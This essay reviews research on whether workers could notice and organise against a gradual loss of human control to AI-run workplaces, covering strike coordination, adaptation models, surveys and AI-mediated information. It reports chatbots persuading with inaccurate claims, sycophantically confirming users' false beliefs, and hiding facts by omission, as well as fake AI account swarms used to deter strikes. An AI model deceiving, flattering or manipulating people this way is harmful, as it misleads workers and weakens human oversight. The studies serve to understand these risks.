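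These reasons suggest when the effect should reverse. The annual march was legal, the authorities largely tolerated it, and it belonged to a long campaign, so missing one year did little harm. Expecting others to turn out is more likely to encourage people to join when a single confrontation will either bring down a dictator or end in defeat, especially where even a small protest is illegal. If the police will attack a protest of any size, each person is safer in a larger crowd.

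Knowing that others will strike can encourage a worker to join at first and later tempt the same worker to stay out of it. In the ten-worker depot, Ana will lose her job if she strikes with fewer than five others, so she needs to be sure of five before she joins. If exactly five others are going, the strike depends on her. Once she is sure of all nine, the strike will succeed whether or not she joins, and she may be tempted to stay at work and keep her wages. News that support is growing could therefore help a weak strike but slightly weaken a strong one.

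*Political Activists as Free-Riders (2019)* found the same pattern as in Hong Kong among volunteers canvassing for a large European party during a national election. Volunteers who learned that the others planned to do more than expected did less themselves. This experiment had a better measure of behaviour, because the party's smartphone app recorded the canvassing. But canvassers face no punishment even if they work alone, so they had little reason to want safety in numbers.

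Taking part once can also make people more likely to take part again. In another Hong Kong experiment, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2020), in *Persistent Political Engagement*, used indirect payments to get randomly chosen students to attend one protest. These students were more likely to attend another a year later, although their political beliefs hadn't changed. If workers are similar, a brief stoppage could make a later one easier even if it didn't change anyone's beliefs.

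### Experiments with workers

The closest test among workers, reported in *Leaders in Social Movements*, took place in Myanmar's garment industry shortly before negotiations over the national minimum wage. Boudreau, Macchiavello and colleagues thought it too dangerous to encourage workers to demonstrate, so they designed a safer task with similar incentives. At the end of a Sunday morning session, they asked workers to give up the rest of their only day off to answer a survey on living costs, which the union would use in the negotiations. If everyone in a discussion group of five or six stayed, the researchers would donate 8,000 kyats, about \$5.60, to a training centre for garment workers.

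Some workers heard that a union leader was inviting only one member of their group, and others that the leader was inviting all but one. Attendance was 12 percentage points higher among those who heard that nearly everyone was invited, an increase of more than a third relative to the control group. A personal invitation from a leader made no difference by itself. These results would fit the idea that leaders help mainly by telling people what their colleagues are about to do. But the pandemic cut the experiment short, and a difference this large could easily be chance ($p = 0.152$). The researchers also made the donation depend on the whole group, which gave workers a reason to want others to attend with them.

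An earlier part of the same study gave clearer results. The researchers placed union leaders in some groups for a half-hour discussion of the minimum wage, without announcing who they were. Workers in those groups were noticeably more likely to feel that the group had reached a consensus. Their preferred wage moved about 22% closer to the one union leaders favoured, but no closer to what the typical worker in the group had wanted. So leaders can help workers believe that they agree, but they also influence what the workers agree on. If a union's leaders were relaxed about AI management, their members might become relaxed about it too.

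Studies of real strikes provide less evidence about expectations. *Trust Your Boss or Listen to the Union?*, a survey of 468 union members, found that information from the union and a sense of belonging to it were strongly linked to taking part in strikes, though keen strikers probably also read more of what their union sends them. *How Does Wage Inequality Affect the Labor Movement?* (Biasi, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) includes an information experiment run during the 2023 Hollywood screenwriters' strike, but it was about unequal pay. In this and two other studies, workers who could bargain well on their own were more likely to withdraw support from their union when pay was unequal. The workers who are hardest to replace may therefore be among the first to drop out.

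### From the street to the workplace

Workers have a tool that the marchers in Leipzig lacked, the strike ballot. Because the vote is secret, workers can say what they want without exposing themselves, so they don't need to falsify their preferences. The result becomes common knowledge when the union announces it. Nobody has to go first, either. If the ten depot workers agree to strike only when at least six vote for it, voting yes is safe because otherwise there is no strike.

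Voting for a strike is easier than going on one. In Hong Kong, 17% of students planned to march, but only 3% did. A union can check its support by asking members to do something harder than vote. New Labor Forum's *Quantitative Data Tools for Service Sector Organizing* (2021) describes a union that used membership cards to track who turned out while it prepared for a strike. The strike never happened, but the union kept using the cards and eventually had records on more than 100,000 members.

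The gap between intention and action may be smaller at work than it was in Hong Kong. A student in a city of seven million can skip a march unnoticed, but a crane driver who crosses a picket line has to face coworkers the next day. Larger numbers also tend to protect strikers, because a company can replace three people much more easily than three hundred, although the US government dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers in 1981. Expecting others to join therefore seems more likely to encourage workers to join a risky strike than it was to encourage students to join the Hong Kong march, at least until the strike is large enough to succeed. No experiment has yet tested this in a real strike.

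A strike is also harder to build up gradually than a weekly march. People in Leipzig marched on Monday evenings and could still go to work on Tuesday, so someone could watch for three weeks and join in the fourth. In an open-ended strike, the first workers to walk out lose wages every day they wait for others to join. Repeated one-day stoppages would be closer to the Leipzig marches, because workers could see how many people took part in one before deciding whether to join the next.

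Workers also learn from a large turnout only what their colleagues think about the issue that brought them out. The banners at St Nicholas Church made the demand plain to everyone who saw them. If 90% of a warehouse's staff walk out over pay, they all learn that their colleagues want more money, but a worker who worries that no human runs the place won't learn whether anyone else shares that worry. To find out, the union would have to ask about it separately on the ballot paper.

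## Would workers notice a slow loss of control?

A ballot question about human control would achieve little if nobody at the warehouse had noticed anything wrong. There may be nothing obvious to notice, because a firm becomes an AI-run institution gradually. For example, software might start by suggesting the rota, the manager gets used to approving it, and a few years later nobody at the warehouse knows how to draw one up.

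AI's effects on employment have often been just as undramatic. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use the firm's Claude models described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Reduced hiring is harder to notice, because nobody knows they would have got a job that was never advertised. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 employed Americans that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. Only about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, though the true figure may well be higher, since the survey left out anyone who was still unemployed. Even so, few workers seem to have had a shock that would make them ask who is in charge.

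Kulveit and colleagues warn that prosperity could mask a loss of control. Better government could also mask it. A state that had handed its administration to AI could have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Similarly, a workplace might have correct pay, instant approval of holiday requests and no bullying supervisor. People tend to look for an explanation when something goes wrong, and very little would be going wrong in these cases.

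Economic growth alone probably wouldn't reassure workers, though. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports a survey of more than 7,300 US adults, who on the whole expected AI to grow the economy but not jobs. Workers are more likely to miss a loss of control if they share in the prosperity, as they would if Patel is right that AI will raise manual wages.

### Shifting baselines

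Even people who are looking for a change may measure it from too recent a date. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly called this problem "shifting baseline syndrome". He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists took the stocks at the start of their own careers as normal and measured any decline from there. Because each generation started with fewer fish than the last, each saw only a modest decline, even when the total loss was enormous.

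Staff turnover could have the same effect at work, but workers who stay for decades can lose track too, as a simple model shows.

Suppose we could measure people's control of an institution on a scale from 0 to 100, and that this control, $x$, starts at 100 and falls by $d$ points a year. A worker has a reference point, $r$, which is the amount of control that seems normal. It also starts at 100, and each year it moves part of the way towards the present level:

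$$r(t) = (1-k)\,r(t-1) + k\,x(t)$$

Here $k$ is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how quickly the worker gets used to things. The loss that the worker feels is the gap between $r$ and $x$. Every year the decline widens this gap by $d$, and getting used to things then closes a share $k$ of it. Eventually the two effects cancel out, and the felt loss settles at

$$\frac{d(1-k)}{k}$$

If control falls by 2 points a year and $k$ is 0.3, the felt loss settles at about 4.7 points.

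| Year | Actual control | What seems normal | Felt loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 99.4 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 5 | 90 | 93.9 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 10 | 80 | 84.5 | 4.5 | 20 |
| 20 | 60 | 64.7 | 4.7 | 40 |
| 30 | 40 | 44.7 | 4.7 | 60 |

After thirty years people have lost most of their control, but the worker feels hardly any worse than in year ten. In the long run, the felt loss depends on how fast control is falling, not on how much is already gone. If workers complained only once they felt a loss of 10 points, they would stay silent unless control fell by more than 4.3 points a year. At 4 points a year, people would lose all their control in 25 years and no worker would complain.

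A sudden loss of control is much easier to feel than a gradual one, but the feeling fades. If control fell by 60 points in one year and then stayed there, the worker would feel a loss of 42 points that year and about 10 by the fifth year. By the eighth, the worker would feel less loss than during the steady decline. Workers who want to use a shock to organise would have a few years at most.

Nobody has measured $k$ for control of an institution, so 0.3 is only an illustration. Researchers have, however, measured how quickly people get used to another slow change.

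### Weather that people stop mentioning

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, studied 2.18 billion Twitter posts written in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They compared the number of posts about the weather in each county each week with the temperature. Since the 1980s, some counties had warmed more than others, and in different seasons, so the researchers could see whether people's reactions to the same unusual week depended on the temperatures they had experienced in recent years.

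People posted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and time of year. But in cold weather, unusually low temperatures stopped attracting extra posts once a county had experienced them for more than five years in a row. People seemed to get used to unusual heat even faster, though this estimate is less precise. The results suggest that people judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to the most recent of those years.

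People had stopped remarking on the weather, but it was still making them unhappy. Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather, to check whether people had simply adapted, for example by buying warmer coats. Extreme temperatures made these posts more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure.

A change that workers had stopped mentioning could therefore still bother them, without their colleagues knowing it.

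The figures also give a rough input for the model. If workers judged control against what they had two to eight years earlier, a decline of 2 points a year would feel like a loss of 4 to 16 points. That range is wide, but even 16 points is far below 60.

Moore and colleagues applied their estimate to climate projections for a high-emissions future. By the end of the century, the United States is much hotter than it was in 1981–2010, but the typical year is only slightly warm compared with what people have recently got used to, and about a quarter of years feel cooler than normal.

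The number of posts is an indirect measure of what people notice, because someone who has stopped posting about hot Junes may know that Junes have become hotter but be bored of the subject. The study also covered only average temperatures. Moore and colleagues expect people would find it harder to get used to storms, floods and wildfires.

### A lake that no longer freezes

In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to make slow change more visible. They told participants about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake where people skated. Half of the participants saw a graph of the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the other half saw a graph showing only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers matched the graphs so that their trends were equally strong.

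They recruited 799 people and analysed the answers of 766. On a scale from 1 to 10, those who saw the lake graph rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5 on average, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. This is a moderate difference (0.40 standard deviations). Strangely, those who saw the lake graph also perceived a larger change in temperature than those who saw the temperatures themselves. A second experiment, with 235 people and records from five real lakes, gave a similar result (7.8 against 6.7).

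Liu and colleagues think yes-or-no data create an illusion of a sudden shift. In another experiment, they generated two graphs from steady trends, one of whether a lake froze and one of temperature. 73% of those who saw the lake graph said it contained a point where the pattern changed, compared with 56% for the temperature graph. People who saw a turning point also tended to rate the effect of climate change higher. Emotion seems to explain part of the result, especially where the trend was unclear, because reading that a lake "did not freeze" is more upsetting than reading that the temperature was "above 29°F".

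The equivalent at work would be a list of plain facts. "Until 2027 the site manager could reverse a dismissal, and now nobody here can" is much harder to ignore than "AI now has more influence over staffing". An organiser could be tempted to exaggerate, because the effect depends partly on an illusion. Liu and colleagues recommend showing yes-or-no data alongside the gradual figures where possible.

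Yes-or-no facts on the list can also hide a change in control if they stay the same when control shifts. For example, a company could truthfully report every year for thirty years that a human signs all its dismissal letters, even if that person had stopped reading them in the third year.

Participants in these experiments saw eighty years of data at a glance, which is very different from living through eighty winters. Liu and colleagues point this out, and they don't know how long the effect lasts. But in a further experiment, people who saw either kind of graph thought climate change had affected the town more than people who saw no graph did, which suggests that any record helps people notice slow change.

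### How far is control like the weather?

Weather is in some ways easier to judge than control. Thermometer readings don't depend on what people are used to, and anyone can look up how cold a winter was in 1950, but nobody has kept comparable records of how much say people have in institutions. Extreme temperatures also remain unpleasant after people stop talking about them, so people still have a reminder. Losing control to a system that sets sensible shifts and pays well might never be unpleasant. Noticing a loss of control would therefore probably be harder than the climate studies suggest.

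In other ways, a loss of control is easier to judge than a warming climate. People miss a warming trend partly because temperatures vary so much from year to year. The right to appeal against a dismissal doesn't vary like that, and a union contract may record exactly what it was. Losing a job or a week's leave to software is also a distinct, harmful event, more like a flood than a mild winter. Workers can also ask a manager why something happened.

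People can also learn about a slow change from others. Moore and colleagues concluded that rising temperatures alone were unlikely to produce widespread support for climate policy, but people also learn about the climate from scientists. Workers could likewise learn about AI-run institutions from someone who has studied them. The climate research is therefore a good reason to doubt that workers would notice a loss of control unaided, but not a reason to doubt that they could understand it once somebody explained it.

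### What are people worried about now?

The surveys show that many people are worried about AI, mostly about its effect on jobs. In 2026, 27% of US workers told the polling firm Gallup that they worried technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier (Saad 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*).

Fearing the loss of a job to automation is different from recognizing a loss of human control, and either can exist without the other. A warehouse picker at a firm still controlled by people might fear being replaced by a robot that its entirely human board has decided to buy. An electrician might have more work than ever, rising wages and no fear of robots, while taking every instruction from a system that no human supervises. In the electrician's case, people have already lost a great deal of control. Physical workers will be most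 like the electrician during the period when they have leverage.

Manual workers already seem to worry less about losing their jobs to AI. A SurveyMonkey poll (2026) found that 37% of technology workers felt less secure in their jobs because of AI, compared with 9% of workers in construction and skilled trades. Manual workers may be right to feel safe, but job loss is the worry most likely to make people pay attention to AI, and it is weakest among those whose labour AI systems would need longest.

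People also tend to think that AI will change the world more than their own work. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of US workers expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their current job by then. Over half of Anthropic's staff expected this of their own jobs. A plumber could be right that AI won't be fixing pipes in 2030 but overlook that it could be running the plumbing company.

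*AI at Work* (2026), a survey by the American think tank Groundwork Collaborative and the pollster Ipsos, covered 1,533 US adults in the workforce in June 2026. Of these, 51% thought widespread use of AI at work would mostly or only benefit owners and executives, while 6% thought most or all of the benefits would go to workers. Two-thirds expected AI to make work worse by eliminating jobs and increasing pressure.

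That grievance is promising for a union because it gives workers someone to blame. But workers who hold it believe that one group of people is gaining at the expense of another, and they assume that the people at the top are still in charge. That may be true of most firms in 2026. If executives lost control, workers who were used to blaming them might be slow to notice, especially if the executives stayed rich.

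### Surveys that come closer to asking about control

A few surveys have covered topics closer to control. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025 for the Anthropic Public Record series, and asked how worried they were about each of 20 possible harms. Job loss was the most common worry, at 64%, including people who were only somewhat worried. "Cognitive dependency", meaning that people become unable to think for themselves, was second at 56%. People mentioned criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue".

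"Going rogue" is the closest item on that list to a loss of control, but it suggests a machine that suddenly turns on its makers. In a gradual loss of control, every system might do what its owner asked. Someone who dismisses the idea of rogue AI could still notice that nobody at their company reads appeals any more.

Anthropic also asked how much disruption people would feel if AI became unavailable the next day. About a third of those who didn't worry about dependency expected significant disruption, compared with about a fifth of those who did. So the people who relied on AI most tended to worry less about relying on it. They may have got used to it, as the shifting-baseline idea would predict, or people who like AI may both use it more and worry about it less. A single survey can't separate these explanations.

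In *Human Purpose in Peril*, a national poll from Elon University, Rainie and Anderson (2026) asked US adults more directly about human abilities. They found that 55% were not confident that people would keep their ability to think critically and evaluate information, while 15% were confident. Among chatbot users, 22% said they had felt manipulated. Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at the Pew Research Center, discussed similar findings with the podcaster Rob Wiblin. According to Wiblin's summary, much of the public's unease comes from fears that AI will degrade core human abilities and is "fundamentally uncontrollable."

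These answers suggest that many people would take the idea of losing control seriously. But they concern people's own minds or the technology as a whole, and none of these surveys reports how many workers think that people are losing control of their workplace. It might be useful to ask workers, "If the software here made a decision that you thought was wrong, could you name someone with the power to change it?" Asking this every year would show whether workers notice when the answer changes. General unease is a less useful measure, because concern that is already widespread may have little room to rise when people lose control of a particular institution. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 50% a year earlier.

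### Why they might notice anyway

Workers can learn about the risk of losing control from other people. Kulveit and colleagues have published their warning, and Bricken talked about "human meat robots" on a popular podcast. A warehouse worker who heard that interview and was then handed an earpiece would probably recognize what Bricken had described.

Mistakes also attract attention, as they did at the Stockholm café, but this warning weakens as the systems improve. If an AI manager makes mistakes every week, people notice while they are still correcting it. They may leave it alone once it almost never makes mistakes.

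Physical workers' direct experience of being managed by AI is the best reason to expect them to notice. A picker who has never opened a chatbot can still have a rota, a target and a disciplinary record that software produced. Groundwork Collaborative found that 21% of blue-collar workers used AI at work at least monthly, compared with 54% of white-collar workers, but the most closely managed workers may see more of AI's authority than an office worker who uses it to write emails. Being managed by AI can also be unpleasant. Cawley (2026) reports in *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks* that Anthropic found leaders who push AI can make workers feel watched.

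It is less clear how experience with AI affects worry. Makridis, in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, reports that in Gallup's surveys from 2023 to early 2026, frequent users of AI were more than twice as likely as occasional users to fear that their jobs would disappear within five years. In Anthropic's survey, people who used AI at work every day were less worried about job loss than people who didn't use it at all (54% against 70%). Both findings can be right, because Gallup asked about people's own jobs and the comparison was with occasional users, while Anthropic asked about job loss from AI more broadly. Makridis also found that using AI didn't raise anxiety among employees with well-structured management. Good managers may have real grounds for reassuring people about their jobs, but they could also calm workers who had good reason to worry about who was in control.

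A more basic limit is that workers who get their orders through an earpiece know the orders come from software, but not whether anyone controls the software. The job would feel the same whether a human board had chosen every target or had spent ten years approving whatever the system proposed. An assistant at the Andon Labs shop could hardly have known from the shop floor that people at the lab had reviewed the dismissal.

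Office staff and middle managers are better placed than physical workers to see what happens at the top. They draft the board papers and know whether anyone reads them. But they have little power to halt physical work, so an effective warning would often have to pass from them to the workers who can. The two groups may not talk much, and by then the company may employ few office staff or middle managers.

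### Measuring human influence

Kulveit and colleagues would like someone to measure the loss directly. They propose indicators for each part of society:

- For the economy, they suggest AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, and the amount that AI systems spend unsupervised.
- For culture, they suggest the share of popular content that people rather than AI systems mainly create, and how common and how deep people's relationships with AI are.
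- For politics, they suggest the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it, along with AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces. They would also track whether voting and other democratic methods still affect what happens.

Publishing such figures every year would give people a fixed reference point. In the model, this sets $k$ to zero, so the felt loss after thirty years is the full 60 points. People would still have to look at the figures and care about them. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that institutions attend to visible crises and neglect slow structural risks, but the support for this is a theoretical simulation.

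Companies could already produce some of these numbers. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. These figures strongly suggest that people can't check all of the work. They don't measure control, though, because an agent that spends all night on a task a person chose hasn't taken any decisions away from that person.

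Decisions are harder to count than hours. If an AI system recommends closing a depot and an executive approves this after ten seconds, a company that wants to look well run will count it as a human decision. Kulveit and colleagues say that distinguishing helpful AI assistance from a harmful loss of human influence is an unsolved problem. Recording how often reviewers overrule the software would help a little, but a low rate could mean either that reviewers have stopped reading the recommendations or that the software is usually right. An auditor could distinguish the two by inserting a few plainly wrong recommendations and checking whether anyone catches them.

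National statistics would also mean little to someone loading lorries. A union could do something similar for a single workplace by recording which decisions a named person can reverse, and whether anyone reversed one that year. If it checked the same list every January, a new recruit could see what the job had been like ten years earlier. Most answers would be yes or no, so changes should be easy to spot. Workers would still need to hear the results, which may depend on the AI systems that choose and summarise what they read.

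## Would AI-mediated information hide a loss of control or reveal it?

Workers might hear about a union's yearly check through a news feed, a chatbot or the company's own app. All of these can carry AI-mediated information, meaning news, answers and messages that AI systems select, summarise or write. An AI-run institution that supplied such a system could use it to hide people's loss of control from workers, but the same kind of system could also explain that loss in plain language to any worker who asked.

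AI-mediated information could affect what workers believe, what they think their colleagues believe, and whether they can reach those colleagues. Most research on AI has looked at the first effect. Older research on censorship and social media suggests that the other two may matter more for whether people act.

### Changing a worker's mind

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on persuasion by chatbots, which involved 76,977 British adults. People talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a view on one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with the view from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, they moved about 9 points towards the model's side. A month after talking to GPT-4o,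 one of the models, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the change.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with facts, or with claims that looked like facts. Telling a model to focus on information made it 27% more persuasive than only telling it to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. They estimated that the most effective combination of settings had an effect of about 16 points, and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. With those settings, about 30% of the models' claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

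A union official who tried to correct those claims would struggle to keep up. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. The models moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, including four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. The advantage seems to come from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the models produced 294 words in under a second. Models limited to human speed and length did no better than debaters given extra coaching.

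Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods. Whether they thought a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

But most of the persuasion wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A company that relied on persuasion to keep its staff content would have to keep persuading them.

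### Persuasion in ordinary use

All these participants had agreed, for money, to discuss a political issue with a stranger or a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot hides its persuasion in everyday conversations. They built a chatbot platform, which 3,160 American voters first used for four weeks. Some of these voters then got a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.

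Eight weeks of the hidden campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues estimate that if basic income were on the ballot, the hidden campaign would shift the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

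The hidden campaign had little effect partly because the chatbot rarely had an opening to mention basic income. It brought up the topic in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never saw it do so, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Even among participants who saw the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark in a conversation about something else is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Participants also became slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased, and less willing to keep using it.

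This is reassuring about chatbots that people choose for themselves. A company's own assistant would have more chances to persuade workers, because they talk to it about work and can't switch to a competitor if it seems biased. That might not help much, since participants whose habits led to more than twice as many persuasive conversations were no more persuaded. But the company could require each worker to discuss its new management system with a friendly chatbot in a training session. This would be much like a side experiment in which Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. The participants' opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations compared with people who got a balanced version, and a difference of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

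An AI assistant may be able to hide a loss of control by omitting facts, without persuading anyone of anything. If a worker asks who decided to close the night shift, the assistant can truthfully reply that the operations team did, and leave out that the team approves whatever the software proposes. Velez and colleagues point out that outsiders can detect hidden persuasion by putting the same questions to a chatbot over time and watching for changes in its answers. An omission is harder to catch this way, because the auditor has to know what is missing.

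### Chatbots that agree with their users

Chatbots can also distort what people believe without anyone intending it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from about a week in December 2025. It used AI classifiers to look for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgments or important personal decisions to the chatbot. Raymond Douglas co-wrote both this paper and *Gradual Disempowerment*.

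Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 such cases daily. When moderate cases are included, at least one of the risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about society and culture, but in less than 1% of those about software.

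Claude misled people more often by agreeing too readily with what they already thought than by inventing things, which was rare. For example, some users suspected that colleagues or the government were watching them, and Claude treated ordinary events as proof, using words such as "CONFIRMED".

AI systems could make a loss of control harder to recognise if they tend to agree with their users. They would tend to confirm the views of workers who assumed that managers were in charge, as well as those of workers who imagined a machine conspiracy in a firm that people still ran. After enough false alarms, colleagues might ignore a justified warning.

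Users seem to like being agreed with. Sharma and colleagues found that users rated conversations with moderate or severe risks positively more often than conversations in general. A developer that trained its chatbot on such ratings could therefore accidentally make the problem worse. These risks also appeared to become more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, although this may only reflect a change in who was leaving ratings.

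The study provides little evidence about how often people come to harm, because a single transcript rarely shows what someone does next. The classifiers detected signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations. That is probably an underestimate, since few people return to tell a chatbot that it misled them.

Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AI systems working alone. If the humans in those teams defer to the AI, the work may drift away from human values while people still appear to be doing it. A manager who asks a chatbot what to do and copies out the answer is a small example. Workers might well ask that manager whether people still run the company.

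### Which posts do censors remove?

Governments that fear unrest have a strong reason to work out which kinds of information threaten them. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) studied which posts Chinese censors removed. In the first half of 2011, they downloaded about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics from 1,382 websites before censors could remove them, then checked repeatedly to see which had disappeared. They chose 127,283 of these posts at random for closer analysis.

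Chinese censors removed posts that might bring people together for a protest or other collective action, including posts that supported the government. During such events they removed about 80% of posts about them, whether they supported or opposed the government, compared with about 10% of posts on other topics, according to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting round internet censorship. Harsh criticism of the state and its leaders did not make a post more likely to be removed. These findings show what Chinese officials feared, but they don't prove that the fear was justified.

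A company that followed the same policy would let its workers complain. It might answer each complaint promptly and kindly, since managers can learn from private complaints where trouble is starting. It would block only calls to gather, such as a message suggesting that everyone meet in the car park at noon. In 2011 Chinese censors mostly read posts by hand, and a single website could employ up to 1,000 of them. AI could do the same work far more cheaply. An AI system that summarised a busy group chat could also leave the invitation out of the summary without deleting the original message.

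Lifting censorship doesn't guarantee that people will read what was censored. For *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) gave Beijing university students free access to the uncensored internet. The experiment involved 1,800 students, according to Quartz's *Access to the uncensored media changes Chinese views*. Access alone did not lead them to read politically sensitive news. When the researchers also offered temporary incentives, the students started reading it and continued after the incentives ended.

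Students newly exposed to uncensored information were 42.4% more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong and became more pessimistic about China's economy and government, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre. But they passed on little of this to other students. Yang told the American Economic Association that "we need to tell people where to look."

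Even an honest chatbot may therefore change little if workers never ask it who runs their company. Most people don't use chatbots for such questions. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that politics, public policy and social issues came up in about 5.75% of US conversations with Claude during one week in September 2026. An organiser who got each worker to ask one good question might start a lasting habit, but would probably have to approach nearly everyone, because the students told each other so little.

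### More protest without more anger

The best evidence that contact matters separately from belief comes from Russia. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020), in *Social Media and Protest Participation*, studied how VK, the country's dominant social network, affected a wave of protests in 2011. Cities with many VK users could differ from those with few in other ways, so the researchers used the home cities of students who had been at university with VK's founder, where VK happened to have a head start. They compared these with the home cities of people who had studied at the same university several years earlier or later.

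Enikolopov and colleagues estimated that a 10% increase in VK's reach made a protest 4.6% more likely and raised the number of protesters by 19%. They later published an *Online Corrigendum to “Social Media and Protest Participation”*, so it is safer to treat these figures as approximate.

VK also increased support for the government. It seems to have increased protest by helping people coordinate rather than by spreading criticism. Cities whose users were split between VK and Facebook had fewer protests. The effect also showed a threshold, which makes sense if a network is of little use for organising until enough people are on it.

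These findings suggest that better information may not be enough. Workers with mild opinions and a shared group chat could be more likely to act than angrier workers who have no way to reach one another. If every worker got news and advice only from a personal AI assistant, the workforce would be like a city divided among thousands of networks with one user each.

### Ten private answers

Suppose the ten workers at the depot each ask an assistant whether any person at the company can still reverse a dismissal, and it truthfully tells them all that nobody can. Every worker now knows this, but it isn't common knowledge, so they may be no closer to a strike. Ana doesn't know whether Ben asked. If he did, she doesn't know what he learned, because the assistant words each answer for the person asking.

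Suppose Ana thinks that each of her nine colleagues has a 70% chance of striking if they know the answer. If someone reads it out in the canteen, she can put the chance that at least five will join her at about 90%. If they can only ask the assistant privately, and she thinks each has a 40% chance of having done so, then each colleague's chance of striking is

$$0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.28$$

and the chance that at least five will join her is about 8%. Even this is generous, because every colleague who did ask has the same doubts about Ana.

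Broadcast news avoids this problem because someone who sees a report about a factory knows that many neighbours have seen it too. A personalised feed could show the same report to the same people and leave each of them unsure who else had received it. Personalisation added very little to persuasion in the British experiments, but it may do much more to hinder coordination.

Designers could fix this fairly easily by having an assistant show everyone at the depot the same line, such as "Eight people here asked this question this month." If the workers all knew that everyone saw it, the line would work much like an announcement in the canteen. Whoever controls the assistant would decide whether to include it.

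### Invented colleagues

A system could also mislead workers about what their colleagues think. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn about swarms of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities, coordinate with one another and adapt to replies with little human oversight. Such a swarm could plant the same opinion in many communities and make it look like the majority view. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which is about democracy in Africa, raises the same concern and suggests the accounts could pose as members of the local community.

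Most of this is a forecast. Earlier influence campaigns often achieved little. During Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. But Schroeder and colleagues think AI removes some of the limits of campaigns run by hand, such as their cost and slow pace.

A company would need far fewer fake accounts than a foreign government would. Twenty invented employees saying on an internal forum that they were fairly happy with the scheduling system might persuade a real employee that objecting was pointless. In Granovetter's threshold model, this can stop a strike without changing anyone's opinion of the system, because it lowers the number of others each worker expects to act. The company could also use fake accounts to call for a strike too early, then identify and sack the few workers who responded.

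Exposing fake accounts might not repair the damage. Workers who learned of them would have reason to doubt other accounts, including that of a real colleague who was trying to organise them. Schroeder and colleagues expect people who lose trust in public platforms to move into private groups, which are safer but reach fewer people.

Physical workers have some protection against bots that flood online discussion, because those who share a site can check that a colleague exists and ask what they think. A walkout, like the marches in Leipzig, is also hard to fake, because people have to take part in person and lose wages.

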